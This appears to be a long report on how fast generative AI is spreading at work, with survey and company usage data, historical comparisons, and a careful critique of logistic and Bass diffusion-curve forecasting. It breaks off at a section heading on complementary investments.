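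Across the whole workforce, people still use AI for a small share of their working hours. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the tracker's estimate that in May 2026 workers used generative AI in 6.3% of all work hours, compared with 0.5% to 3.5% in the earlier estimate, and saved time worth 2.2% of all hours. The 45% of workers who use it therefore spend an average of about 14% of their working time with it, or between five and six hours of a forty-hour week, and save about two hours. These figures are based on workers' own estimates, and few people time themselves.

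People in the same job differ widely in how much they use AI. Bick and colleagues found that age, education and sex explained little about who used AI for many tasks. Experience with AI explained more, because workers who had used it for at least six months applied it to more of their work. People may learn what AI is good for by using it, in which case each worker's use should keep rising as recent adopters gain practice. Or the people who found AI most useful may have been the first to try it, in which case later adopters may never use it as much.

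### What the companies' own records show

AI companies' records of how people use their products avoid some of the guesswork in surveys. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organisations. It measured use in output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. OpenAI employed or paid all of the researchers.

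Total output, measured in tokens, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output from firms that had joined by June 2025 grew about fourfold, which accounts for about half of the total growth (three of the six units added for each unit at the start). A count of adopting firms would have missed that half. Tokens are an imperfect measure of intensity, because longer answers raise the total even if people don't use ChatGPT for more work. Use sped up in early 2026 at the same time among firms that had joined in different years, which suggests a change in the product or its models more than gradual learning by each firm.

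Among American public companies, the typical adopter had 2,934 employees and the typical non-adopter 424, but larger adopters used ChatGPT less per employee. Within firms, trainees and other early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user, while executives sent fewer. The light use that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues is therefore a poor guide to how much their staff use AI.

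Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes a similar series called the Economic Index. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million conversations and found that the share in which people handed Claude a whole task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39% between late 2024 and August 2025. The report groups these conversations with those in which people mainly give feedback while Claude does the task, and calls both "automation". Together they made up 49% of conversations, overtaking collaborative use for the first time. The lead was fragile, since automation came to 45% when the researchers re-sorted the conversations with an older model, and Anthropic's next edition, in January 2026, had collaboration ahead again by 52% to 45%.

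Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate far more, with 77% of their use counting as automation. Much of that follows from the setup, since a program that sends Claude a thousand invoices does so without any back-and-forth. The index also covers only one company's customers, and a change in how people work is hard to distinguish in it from a change in who chooses Claude.

*This Time Is Different* (2026) follows three waves of AI through 4.8 million scientific papers published between 1950 and 2024: deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), natural language processing and generative AI. Generative AI spread within months, where the earlier waves took years, and it spread more evenly across fields. Scientists who used it also worked in smaller teams. The paper concludes that generative AI largely removes the need for complementary assets, since a biologist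 can use a chatbot without recruiting a computer scientist. This is a good explanation of fast adoption. But the data are counts of papers and end two years after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show whether scientists who want to do much of their research with AI will have to reorganise their laboratories.

### AI beside the computer, the internet and the electric motor

Appel and colleagues call the speed of AI adoption unprecedented. Esposito and Zhang tested that claim by comparing AI with earlier technologies at the same age. They work for micro1, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, but their adoption figures come from public surveys.

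They mark three stages in each technology's history: the breakthrough, the first usable product and the mass standard. For AI, these were the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 and ChatGPT in November 2022. For the personal computer, these were the microprocessor in 1971, the first mass-market machines in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981. They count a technology's age from the first usable product, which for the internet means its commercial opening in 1995.

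The table shows the share of American workers using each technology at work, with time counted from each of the three stages. Esposito and Zhang give no breakthrough date for the internet, so the first row uses 1969, when its forerunner ARPANET carried its first message. The last row uses 1995 again.

| Clock starts at | Generative AI | Personal computer | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 45% after 13½ years | 25% after 13 years | 42% after 32 years |
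| First usable product | 45% after 7 years | 25% after 7 years | 42% after 6 years |
| Mass standard | 45% after 3½ years | 25% after 3 years | 42% after 6 years |

AI is well ahead of every other technology in the comparison if counted from ChatGPT, and level with the internet if counted from GPT-2. The internet drops from joint first place to last if counted from 1969. AI is ahead of the personal computer on all three start dates, so that comparison is the safest, but it still depends on what counts as the start of AI. Brooks, for example, begins his history of neural networks in 1943.

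GPT-2 is a debatable starting point because few people outside research ever used it. ChatGPT is debatable too, since companies had been selling writing tools built on its predecessor, GPT-3, since about 2020. Someone who wants AI adoption to look exceptionally fast will prefer ChatGPT, because counting from GPT-2 makes it look ordinary.

In 1984 an employer had to buy a computer for each person who used one, at a cost of thousands of dollars, while a worker in 2023 could open a free chatbot on a computer that was already on the desk. AI therefore spread quickly partly because computers and the internet were already widespread. At home, between 39% and 45% of adults used generative AI five to six years after GPT-2. Internet access reached that share of households in its fifth year, computers in their 22nd and electric service in its 26th. Household figures overstate use of the older technologies,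 because one computer counts for a whole household, including members who never use it, so AI's lead is probably larger than it appears.

Electric motors offer a rough comparison for how intensively AI is used. Motors supplied a tenth of American factory power eight years after the 1896 transmission line from Niagara Falls, which Esposito and Zhang treat as electricity's first usable product. The nearest equivalent for AI is its share of work hours, which was 6.3% seven years after GPT-2. Horsepower and hours measure different things, but AI's adoption looks much more like electricity's in this comparison than in counts of users.

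### Jobs and output so far

Most firms say AI has not changed how many people they employ. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two rounds of a Census Bureau question about the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% of firms reported no change, and two years later 95.7% did. The rest split almost evenly between firms that had added staff and firms that had cut staff.

Payroll records are consistent with this. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries by how much of their work language models could do. From late 2022 to early 2026, the more exposed industries lost slightly more jobs at existing workplaces, but the difference was smaller than its margin of error. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Their first results, in 2025, ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The estimate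 Esposito and Zhang cite, which covers two years after adoption, rules out effects larger than 2%.

The main evidence on the other side concerns young people. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to other occupations. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, repeated the method on career profiles and put the gap at 20% by August 2026, and at 7% for workers of all ages. The technology industry's hiring boom ended in the same period, so AI may not account for the whole gap. The Danish results do not contradict these findings, because a study that follows people who have jobs and use chatbots does not include graduates whom nobody hired.

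Flat totals are also consistent with a gradual effect from AI. In Esposito and Zhang's model, AI makes existing work cheaper and also encourages people to start businesses. If a large gain in AI's efficiency arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6%, which payroll data would have shown. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23% and then recover. Payroll statistics could not distinguish that decline from no effect, so they are good evidence against a sudden shock but almost none about a slow one.

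Gallup found in May 2026 that 65% of employees at organisations with AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. In Yu and colleagues' sample, companies that used AI deeply had higher profit margins, after a dip at the intermediate stages, but no more revenue per employee. The higher margins may reflect profitable companies being able to afford more AI. Adoption often comes before gains largely because the gains also depend on other investments.

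The time savings reported so far would be hard to detect in national statistics. Workers say AI saves them 2.2% of their hours. If they spent all of that time producing more, output per hour would be about 2.2% higher than without AI. Spread over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to May 2026, that is around 0.6 percentage points a year, and American productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next. Workers may also use some of the saved time to finish early.

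Productivity figures would not include gains at home. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tracked browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that adopted ChatGPT spent no less time on useful tasks such as job searches and study, but much more on leisure sites. The economists infer from a model that ChatGPT made the useful tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. That range depends heavily on the model, and the data exclude phones. Richer and younger households adopted ChatGPT faster, and the gap widened over the period.

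### How earlier forecasts did

Firms have been good at predicting their own AI use a few months ahead. According to Yu and colleagues, 19.8% of American firms used AI in late April 2026 and 23.0% expected to be using it within six months. By October, 24% were using it. Gowder reports that at the end of 2025 just over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, which was also about right. In October 2025, 14% expected to use AI in producing goods and services by the spring, but that forecast can't be checked because the Census Bureau changed the question the next month.

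Extrapolating from a few months of data gave worse forecasts. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of Census figures headed "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", which many people took as a sign that the boom was fading. But the share of all firms using AI grew by 4.0 percentage points in the year to October 2025, compared with 2.3 points the year before. Use among the largest firms then climbed through 2026 to the 41% that Willison charted.

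Longer-range forecasts of adoption have tended to be too high or too vague to check. In October 2023 Gartner predicted that more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI models or deployed applications built on them by 2026. The Census figures, 24% overall and 41% for large firms, are far below that. The 69% of firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey is much closer, but it counts every kind of AI. A survey of multinationals alone might prove Gartner right. The prediction would have been more useful if Gartner had named the survey to check it against.

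Researchers have also tried to predict which occupations would use AI by scoring how many of each job's tasks it could help with. Bick and colleagues compared such scores with what workers reported. Some scores explained about half the variation between occupations, which is good for a forecast based on capability alone. One measure implied that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17% did, probably because they handle confidential records. Special education teachers, computer repairers and laundry workers used it about twice as much as predicted, because the scores gave too little weight to the planning and looking things up that these hands-on jobs also involve.

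Revenue forecasts for the leading AI companies have recently been too low. In May 2023 analysts expected the chipmaker Nvidia to sell about $7 billion in the following quarter. Nvidia forecast $11 billion and then sold $13.5 billion, mostly because AI developers were buying its chips. OpenAI expected revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025, according to documents that *The New York Times* saw in September 2024, and took in about $13 billion. Anthropic's main forecast for 2025 was $2.2 billion, *The Information* reported early that year. Its sales rose from a rate of about $1 billion a year in January to more than $5 billion a year by August, so it must have passed the forecast well before December.

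These forecasts do not show that AI revenue forecasts are low on average, because all three companies were already succeeding when people made them, and a start-up that misses its target gets much less attention. An older forecast was far too high. In 2013 Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, told colleagues she hoped Watson, the system that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would bring in $10 billion a year within a decade, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. IBM spent billions of dollars on health-data companies to support Watson, and in 2022 sold much of that business, reportedly for about $1 billion.

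Most of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect from AI so far. Over the three years from the survey, to around the end of 2028, they expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

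## What diffusion curves can and cannot forecast

The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey gave their expectations of AI three years ahead. Forecasters who want a firmer basis often fit a diffusion curve to past use and extend it. Such curves fit the completed histories of many technologies much better than they forecast adoption that is still under way.

### The logistic curve

The most common diffusion curve, the logistic, is a formula for the idea that a technology spreads from its users to the people they meet. Let *y* be the share of the population using it, *L* the saturation level and *k* the growth rate. While users are rare, almost everyone they meet is a possible new user, and use grows by a fraction *k* a year. As *y* approaches *L*, fewer possible users remain and growth slows in proportion:

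dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/L)

The equation is easiest to solve through the ratio of users to people who will adopt but have not yet done so, y/(L − y). Differentiating this ratio shows that it grows at the constant rate *k* from beginning to end. Starting from a share y₀, that gives:

y(t) = L / (1 + [(L − y₀)/y₀]·e^(−kt))

Use grows fastest at the turning point, when it reaches *L*/2, and the second half of the curve mirrors the first. *L* sets how far the technology spreads, *k* sets how fast it spreads, and *y*₀ sets when.

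The economist Zvi Griliches made the curve a standard tool with *Hybrid Corn* (1957). He fitted it to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in different American regions, and explained the differences by profit. Seed companies entered the most profitable regions first, farmers switched faster where they gained more, and the share levelled off lower where they gained little. Griliches found each saturation level by trial, replotting the data on special graph paper until the points fell on a straight line, which works only after most of the adoption has already happened.

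In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), Edwin Mansfield tracked how twelve inventions spread among the large firms in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. Firms copied each other faster when an invention was more profitable and cheaper to install. Some inventions reached every major firm within ten years, and others took more than twenty.

### The Bass model

A logistic curve cannot start from zero, because without users nobody can persuade anyone. In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass solved this by giving people two reasons to buy:

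dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here *F* is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought. The coefficient *p* is the chance per year that someone who has not yet bought does so without being influenced by earlier buyers, for example after seeing an advertisement. The coefficient *q* measures the influence of earlier buyers, which grows with *F*. The number of buyers is *F* times the market size, *m*. If *p* is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve with *k* equal to *q*.

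Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, give the solution:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t))

Sales peak when (p + qF)(1 − F) is largest, which happens at F = ½ − p/(2q), a little before half the market has bought. Putting that share into the solution gives the time of the peak:

t = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

With *p* at 0.003 and *q* at 0.25 a year, sales peak after about 17 years. The formula for the time to peak does not include market size, but a forecaster still needs it, because the same early sales imply a different *p* and *q* for each market size. If *q* is smaller than *p*, sales fall from the first day.

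Bass fitted the model to eleven household products, including refrigerators, air conditioners and steam irons. He also used a few years of sales to forecast that American colour television sales would peak in 1968, which was about right. Later tests have been less favourable to the model.

### How long countries waited

These curves describe how a technology spreads after it reaches a market. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long technologies take to reach a market, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average lag ranged from under a decade for the internet to more than a century for steam and motor ships, and newer technologies generally had shorter lags.

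Few countries have records of who adopted what and when, so Comin and Hobijn inferred these lags from how growth in quantities such as shipping tonnage and electricity output curved over time. The 45 years is not comparable with the 32-year median that Gross and colleagues found, because Comin and Hobijn count from invention and include many poor countries.

The shortening lags fit the speed with which chatbots reached most of the world, but arrival is only the beginning of adoption. Comin and Martí Mestieri found in 2018 that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, while falling further behind in how intensively they used them. In 2006, Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito examined about 115 technologies and found that diffusion did not follow a logistic curve once they counted intensity of use. Because the logistic is a formula for counting adopters,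 forecasters have much less reason to expect an S-curve in the share of working hours people spend with AI or the number of tokens firms buy.

### One beginning, three endings

Suppose 2% of workers use a new tool and *k* is 0.6 a year. The table shows the logistic curve for three saturation levels.

| Years from start | Saturation at 30% | Saturation at 60% | Saturation at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
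| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 13% | 17% | 18% |
| 6 | 22% | 33% | 43% |
| 10 | 29% | 56% | 89% |

After two years, use has tripled and the three curves are within 0.6 percentage points of each other. A survey of 1,000 workers that finds 6% using the tool has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The pollster would need to survey about 24,000 workers to shrink that margin to 0.3 points, half the gap between the highest and lowest curves.

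Even that survey would not settle the matter, because the forecaster has to estimate *k* from the same figures. A tool whose adoption will stop at 30% also reaches 6.3% after two years if its *k* is 0.66. A tool that will stop at 60%, with a *k* of 0.63, stays within half a point of the 100% curve for the first four years. After ten years it has reached 57%, while the 100% curve has reached 89%.

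By year four, forecasters with a good survey could rule out the 30% level, since that curve would already be close to its turning point. They still could not distinguish a tool that most workers will use from one that all will use.

### Why the beginning reveals so little

The term that slows growth, 1 − y/L, is close to 1 while use is low. At the start of the example, use grows at a yearly rate of 0.56 if it will level off at 30% of people and 0.59 if it will reach everyone. That small difference is the only evidence about the saturation level, and noise easily hides it.

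*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem applies to S-curves in general. Early data give a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the saturation level or the turning point. After the turning point, new data improve the estimate of the saturation level but hardly affect the estimate of the growth rate.

The logistic curve is a favourable case for forecasting. Three perfectly accurate readings would be enough to work out all its parameters, because its formula slows growth in a fixed way from the start. Sandberg and colleagues construct another S-curve in which nothing slows growth until use reaches half the saturation level. Before then, curves with different saturation levels are identical, so no amount of accurate data could tell them apart.

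Real markets may resemble that second curve. If early adopters and the later majority differ in what they want and whom they listen to, early figures describe only the early adopters. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve anyway will get a saturation level, but it will reflect the choice of formula.

Different formulas also give different forecasts. Growth starts to slow at 37% of the saturation level on the Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, and at 50% on the logistic. If growth starts to slow when 20% of people use a product, the logistic implies that adoption will level off at 40% and the Gompertz that it will level off at 54%. In 1998, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known curves and found that how well a formula fit the data was a poor guide to which curve had generated it.

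Early estimates of the saturation level tend to be too low, close to twice the current level, and early estimates of the turning point tend to be too soon, close to the present. On a logistic curve these are the same mistake, because the turning point comes at half the saturation level. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an early estimate of the saturation level as a minimum, unless there is reason to think that growth began to slow unusually early.

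Their examples include oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have forecast an imminent peak many times since, but production kept rising. In July 2020 a team fitted a curve to COVID-19 cases and forecast that infections would peak that October and total 14 million. By September 2021 the world had counted at least ten times as many. There was plenty of data in both cases, but new oil fields and new waves of infection made the forecasts wrong.

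### Simulated fits and a test on solar panels

Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the uncertainty in S-curve forecasts in 1994. They generated S-curves, added random noise, hid the later part and fitted a logistic to what remained, tens of thousands of times. Their rule of thumb is that a fit will put the saturation level within 20% of the truth, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. So the saturation level becomes fairly clear at about the midpoint, when growth stops accelerating. Because their data came from true logistic curves, the rule is optimistic for a market that follows some other shape.

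Knowing one of the parameters in advance seems to help. In 500 trials, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy readings from before the turning point of a curve whose saturation level was 1. Their average estimate of that level was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they already knew it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their method initially treated every saturation level between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the average of that range is 1, the right answer. Individual estimates also varied slightly more when they knew the growth rate.

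In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, Souyris, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of household solar installations in Austin, Texas. They fitted several models to 33 quarters of data, from 2004 to early 2012, and forecast the next five quarters. A Bass model, which used only the total number of installations, missed the quarterly figures by an average of 47%. A model of each household's choice missed by 16%. It included what the household would save, what panels cost after the city's rebate, how many neighbours within a mile already had them, and whether waiting might be worthwhile.

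Souyris and colleagues explain that solar adoption was at an early stage and had not yet taken on the S shape that the Bass equation fits. With their fitted coefficients, the peak formula puts the busiest quarter for installations about 24 years after the data begin, although the data cover only eight years.

The choice model's 16% error is optimistic, because Souyris and colleagues compared about 30 versions and picked the winner partly by its error on the same five quarters, which were therefore not a fully independent test. Versions without neighbours had errors of 30% to 38%. A version that included neighbours but gave each additional neighbour less weight had an error of 55%, worse than the Bass model. Information about prices and neighbours improved the forecasts a great deal, but only when the model used it in the right way. For AI, the equivalent information would be what a firm pays,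 what it saves and what its competitors do.

### Curves fitted to AI

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, use logistic curves to forecast which American occupations are at risk from AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks on their own. They multiply a score for what AI can do in each occupation by the level of adoption they expect in each city. For the San Francisco Bay Area, they assume a growth rate (*k*) of 0.85, an inflection point in early 2024 and a saturation level of 92%.

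Gupta and Kumar also fitted logistic curves to two real series. Nine yearly figures from McKinsey's surveys, for 2017 to 2025, gave a *k* of 0.25 and an R² of 0.70, meaning that the curve accounts for 70% of the variation. That is poor for a curve with three adjustable numbers and only nine points to match. The share of job advertisements on Indeed that mention AI gave a *k* of 0.13, a turning point in 2030 and an R² of 0.39. Gupta and Kumar reasonably object that the McKinsey series covers every kind of AI and that job advertisements measure demand for AI specialists, but that also means neither series supports a *k* of 0.85. They defend 0.85 as lying between 0.25 and about 2.1. They derive the upper figure from a forecast, Gartner's projection that agents would spread from under 5% of business applications in 2025 to 40% by the end of 2026.

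The result depends heavily on *k*. With a *k* of 0.40, 2.5% of the occupations Gupta and Kumar studied pass their threshold for moderate risk in the Bay Area by 2027. The share is 71% with a *k* of 0.85 and 87% with 1.20. They write that these scenarios bracket the value from job advertisements, but even the lowest *k* is three times that value. At either fitted value, the share would be below 2.5%. The ranking of cities is the same in every scenario, but they built it in by always giving the Bay Area the fastest growth, the earliest turning point and the highest saturation level.

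Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, fitted Gompertz curves to language models, mobile phones, broadband, personal computers and electric vehicles. Language models had the highest growth constant and were the only technology without a slow start, a pattern the paper calls "hyper-growth". The curve for language models had an R² of 0.87.

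The comparison gives little evidence of how fast people took up AI. For the other technologies, the data are counts of phones, computers or subscriptions. For AI, Occhini and colleagues count everyone who speaks a language that at least one chatbot covers. When a company releases the first chatbot that handles Spanish, the total rises by every Spanish speaker, whether or not they use it. This measure of supply suits the paper's subject, which is the languages that AI companies neglect.

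The time scale is a further problem, because Occhini and colleagues kept the fitting stable by measuring time for each technology in standard deviations of its own series. A five-year series and a thirty-year series then have about the same length, so the growth constants cannot rank technologies by speed in calendar years. The fitted turning point for AI also falls midway through the 2020–2024 period, around when ChatGPT came out. It would have been badly wrong as a forecast of use, but it makes sense as a record of coverage, because the most widely spoken languages came first.

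Some forecasters add several curves together, one for each generation of the technology. In *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, a consultant's method for scoring companies, Barr (2026) models a firm's adoption as three overlapping logistic waves, each with its own steepness and midpoint. He makes the third wave 30% less steep than the second because AI agents still work fairly cautiously in practice.

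Waves describe McKinsey's series sensibly. Between 47% and 58% of companies said they used AI in each year from 2018 to 2023, then the share climbed to 88% by 2025. A single logistic curve has a low R² because it cannot follow a plateau and a second climb, which two curves could do easily. But three waves have at least six parameters, and nine data points are too few to determine them. Barr assumes values for some of them. He reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between ten companies' scores for 2021 and their later changes in profit margin, but that result tests the scores, not the timing of the waves.

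### When the product improves as it spreads

A logistic curve fitted to McKinsey's AI adoption figures in 2023 would have leveled off at around 54%. The fit would have passed Debecker and Modis's test, since the data seemed to cover the whole curve. Then generative AI gave companies new reasons to adopt, and the forecast would have failed. Better data on the old product would not have prevented this, because the product itself had changed.

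The tool in the earlier example, which levels off at 30% of workers, shows how suddenly this can happen. After ten years, 29% of workers use it and the share is rising by about 0.6 points a year. If a new version then makes the tool useful to 60% of workers and nothing else changes, growth immediately jumps to about 9 points a year, and two years later 45% of workers use the tool. Even perfect data from the first ten years would not have shown that this jump was coming.

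*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) uses a logistic curve whose saturation level, *u*, rises as related technologies develop. In a simulated network of ten technologies, each linked to five others on average, a technology can reach a plateau and then start growing again because its neighbours have advanced. Computer processors did something similar when single-core speed stalled and manufacturers added more cores. When the model also includes supply, demand and investment, too much investment causes irregular booms and busts.

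The model explains how a plateau can end, but it cannot predict when one would end for AI, because it gives every technology in the network the same parameters and links them at random. Roman and Bertolotti describe the work as theoretical.

Improvement can also raise *k*, or increase use among existing adopters, as probably happened with ChatGPT Enterprise in early 2026. A curve of adopters would not show that extra use. Large language models have changed so much from year to year that a saturation level fitted to AI data describes, at best, the products on sale at the time of the survey. The fitted level is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although a loss of trust or a rise in prices could lower the actual level.

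### Uses that hold up

Diffusion curves forecast best over short periods. Bick and colleagues' figures for generative AI use at work are 33% in August 2024 and 45% in May 2026. A logistic curve can pass through both figures for any saturation level above 45%. The table shows three such curves, extended for one year and for five.

| Assumed saturation level | Growth rate *k* that fits both figures | May 2027 | May 2031 |
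|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 48% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 50% | 59% |
| 100% | 0.29 | 52% | 78% |

The one-year forecasts differ by four points, about the usual difference between surveys of this kind, so a forecaster can reasonably publish 50% with a small margin. The five-year forecasts differ by 28 points, so a forecaster should present them as a range, with the assumed saturation level beside each number. Fast growth is also not evidence of a high saturation level. In the table, the lowest level goes with the highest *k*, because use must have grown quickly to get so close to its limit.

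This is compatible with the solar test, where the Bass model failed within five quarters, because that test scored forecasts of new installations in each quarter, which are much harder to predict than the total. If the share of workers using AI is rising by seven points a year, a 47% error in the growth changes the next year's forecast share by only about three points. A company forecasting its number of new customers would still be off by the full 47%.

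Averaging several curves does not extend the useful forecast horizon by much. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, reports that combined forecasts perform well, particularly when their errors are not closely related. S-curves fitted to the same early data have closely related errors because they all lack the same information about the saturation level. Combining a curve with a different kind of evidence, such as a survey of firms' plans, should help more.

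Forecasters can also borrow parameters from products that have already spread. Maier and Scherer did this for privately owned electric cars in Germany. They started with values of *p* and *q* from published studies of many earlier products, allowed for wide uncertainty around them, and updated them as German registrations came in. They could not estimate the market size from the early data, so they fixed it at 41 million cars, assuming that electric cars would eventually make up most private vehicles. Other market sizes gave similar updated forecasts up to 2040, because growth far from saturation hardly depends on the saturation level.

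The borrowed values gave only a very rough forecast. The middle of their range puts peak sales about 17 years after launch, but moving *q* by one standard deviation either way gives a range of about 11 to 30 years. After adding sales up to January 2026, Maier and Scherer expected new adoption to peak around 2056, about 36 years after the start of their curve. They start it in mid-2020 because sales had suddenly sped up.

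The method's main advantage is that its forecast range reflects how little anyone knew at the start. When Maier and Scherer fitted an ordinary Bass curve to the same registrations, its range was far too narrow and shifted drastically as more data arrived. Forecasts based on two different sets of borrowed values differed at first but later became similar, so a poor choice of comparable products matters less each year. The forecasts remained sensitive to the latest figure, and Maier and Scherer advise waiting for more data when a new reading departs sharply from the trend, as it might when a government changes a subsidy.

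Published values of *p* and *q* come mostly from products that succeeded. For AI, they would give a plausible range of adoption speeds, but not the chance that a particular product fails.

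## Studies of the other investments a new technology needs

Fitted curves show that the video recorder spread much faster than the car, but not why. One explanation is that the car needed more complementary assets. A family with a television could use a video recorder the day they bought it, whereas car owners needed paved roads, fuel stations and mechanics. Economists have studied such requirements since the 1980s, and several teams have now looked for them in firms that use AI.

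### Who has to invest

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, by the economist Teece, examines why inventors often lose their own markets. The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, which combines X-rays into pictures of slices of the body, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. It lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Teece argues that an invention earns money only when combined with manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support. When rivals can copy the invention, the profit goes to whoever controls the ones that are hard to get. General Electric, for example, already sold and serviced X-ray machines in American hospitals.

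Teece sorts these assets by how closely they are tied to the invention. Generic assets, such as the ordinary equipment used to make running shoes, suit many products. With specialised assets, either the asset depends on the invention or the invention depends on the asset. With cospecialised assets, each depends on the other. For example, Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops equipped for it, and that equipment had no other use.

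He wrote for managers deciding what to own and what to contract out, but the distinction also helps forecasters. Firms can get generic assets as soon as they want them. Cospecialised assets take longer to get because each side wants the other to invest first, as supermarkets and food manufacturers did with the barcode. Firms also delay investing until they know which design will win. Early steam cars were more reliable than petrol cars, but petrol became the standard and none of the early steam-car makers survived.

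Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg applied similar reasoning to general-purpose technologies in 1995. They described such technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions" (quoted in David and Wright 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). Users have to invent their own applications, and each improvement in the core technology makes that inventing more productive. Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein later called the users' part "co-invention". In business computing, co-invention cost more when an application was complex or specific to one firm, and software suppliers could do little to help because the work required knowing the customer's processes.

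*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) gives an AI example. The consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP, which also sells it to KPMG's competitors. KPMG connected it to 200,000 pages of notes on its past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants said they saved about ninety minutes a day. Most of the effort went into deciding which of three million documents were worth including. The case comes from a World Economic Forum collection of successes, so it illustrates co-invention but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

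### The electric factory

The best-known historical case is the electrification of American factories. David used it in *Computer and Dynamo* to explain why computers had spread widely with little measured gain in productivity.

According to Devine (1983), steam engines provided about 80% of the power that drove factory machinery around 1900, and electric motors provided less than 5%. Steam power reached the machines through long overhead shafts and belts. Many factories that bought electric motors kept the shafts and belts. In the "group drive" system, one motor turned a section of shaft for a cluster of machines, and the building stayed as it was.

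The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, factories could be single-storey buildings with lighter walls. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, which moved materials through faster. They could also stop one section for changes without stopping the whole plant. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

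David and Wright compare this with total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital produces. In manufacturing, it had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital, as one would expect if the new layouts caused the faster growth.

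David and Wright attribute the surge to factory redesign combined with several other changes. Electricity prices had fallen sharply after regional utilities replaced small local plants. The United States had also ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a new reason to save labour, and a strong investment climate helped them to build. An observer in 1900 who understood that factories had to be rebuilt would still have had little chance of predicting when the surge would come, because the timing depended partly on a war and on immigration law.

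### The productivity J-curve

In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described how such rebuilding distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day, and it moves ten of them to cleaning up data, training colleagues and redesigning the work. Output falls to 90 units a day. Measured productivity also falls by 10%, because statisticians do not count the valuable new working methods as output. Later all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units a day. Measured productivity now rises too much, because the statistics also leave out the new methods as an input. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

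Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found evidence that measured productivity first dips and later rises when listed American firms spend on software and research. The dip is hard for forecasters to interpret, because a technology with no benefits would also produce one.

In February 2026, economists disagreed about whether AI was affecting the economy. Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation figures. He wrote that a J-curve might explain this, or "maybe not". Brynjolfsson argued that the upturn had begun. New official figures had cut the estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing, which implied more output per worker. But the 403,000 jobs removed from the estimate are only about a quarter of 1% of American employment, so the revision adds about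 a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth. It also cannot show that AI was the cause.

### When one step becomes cheaper

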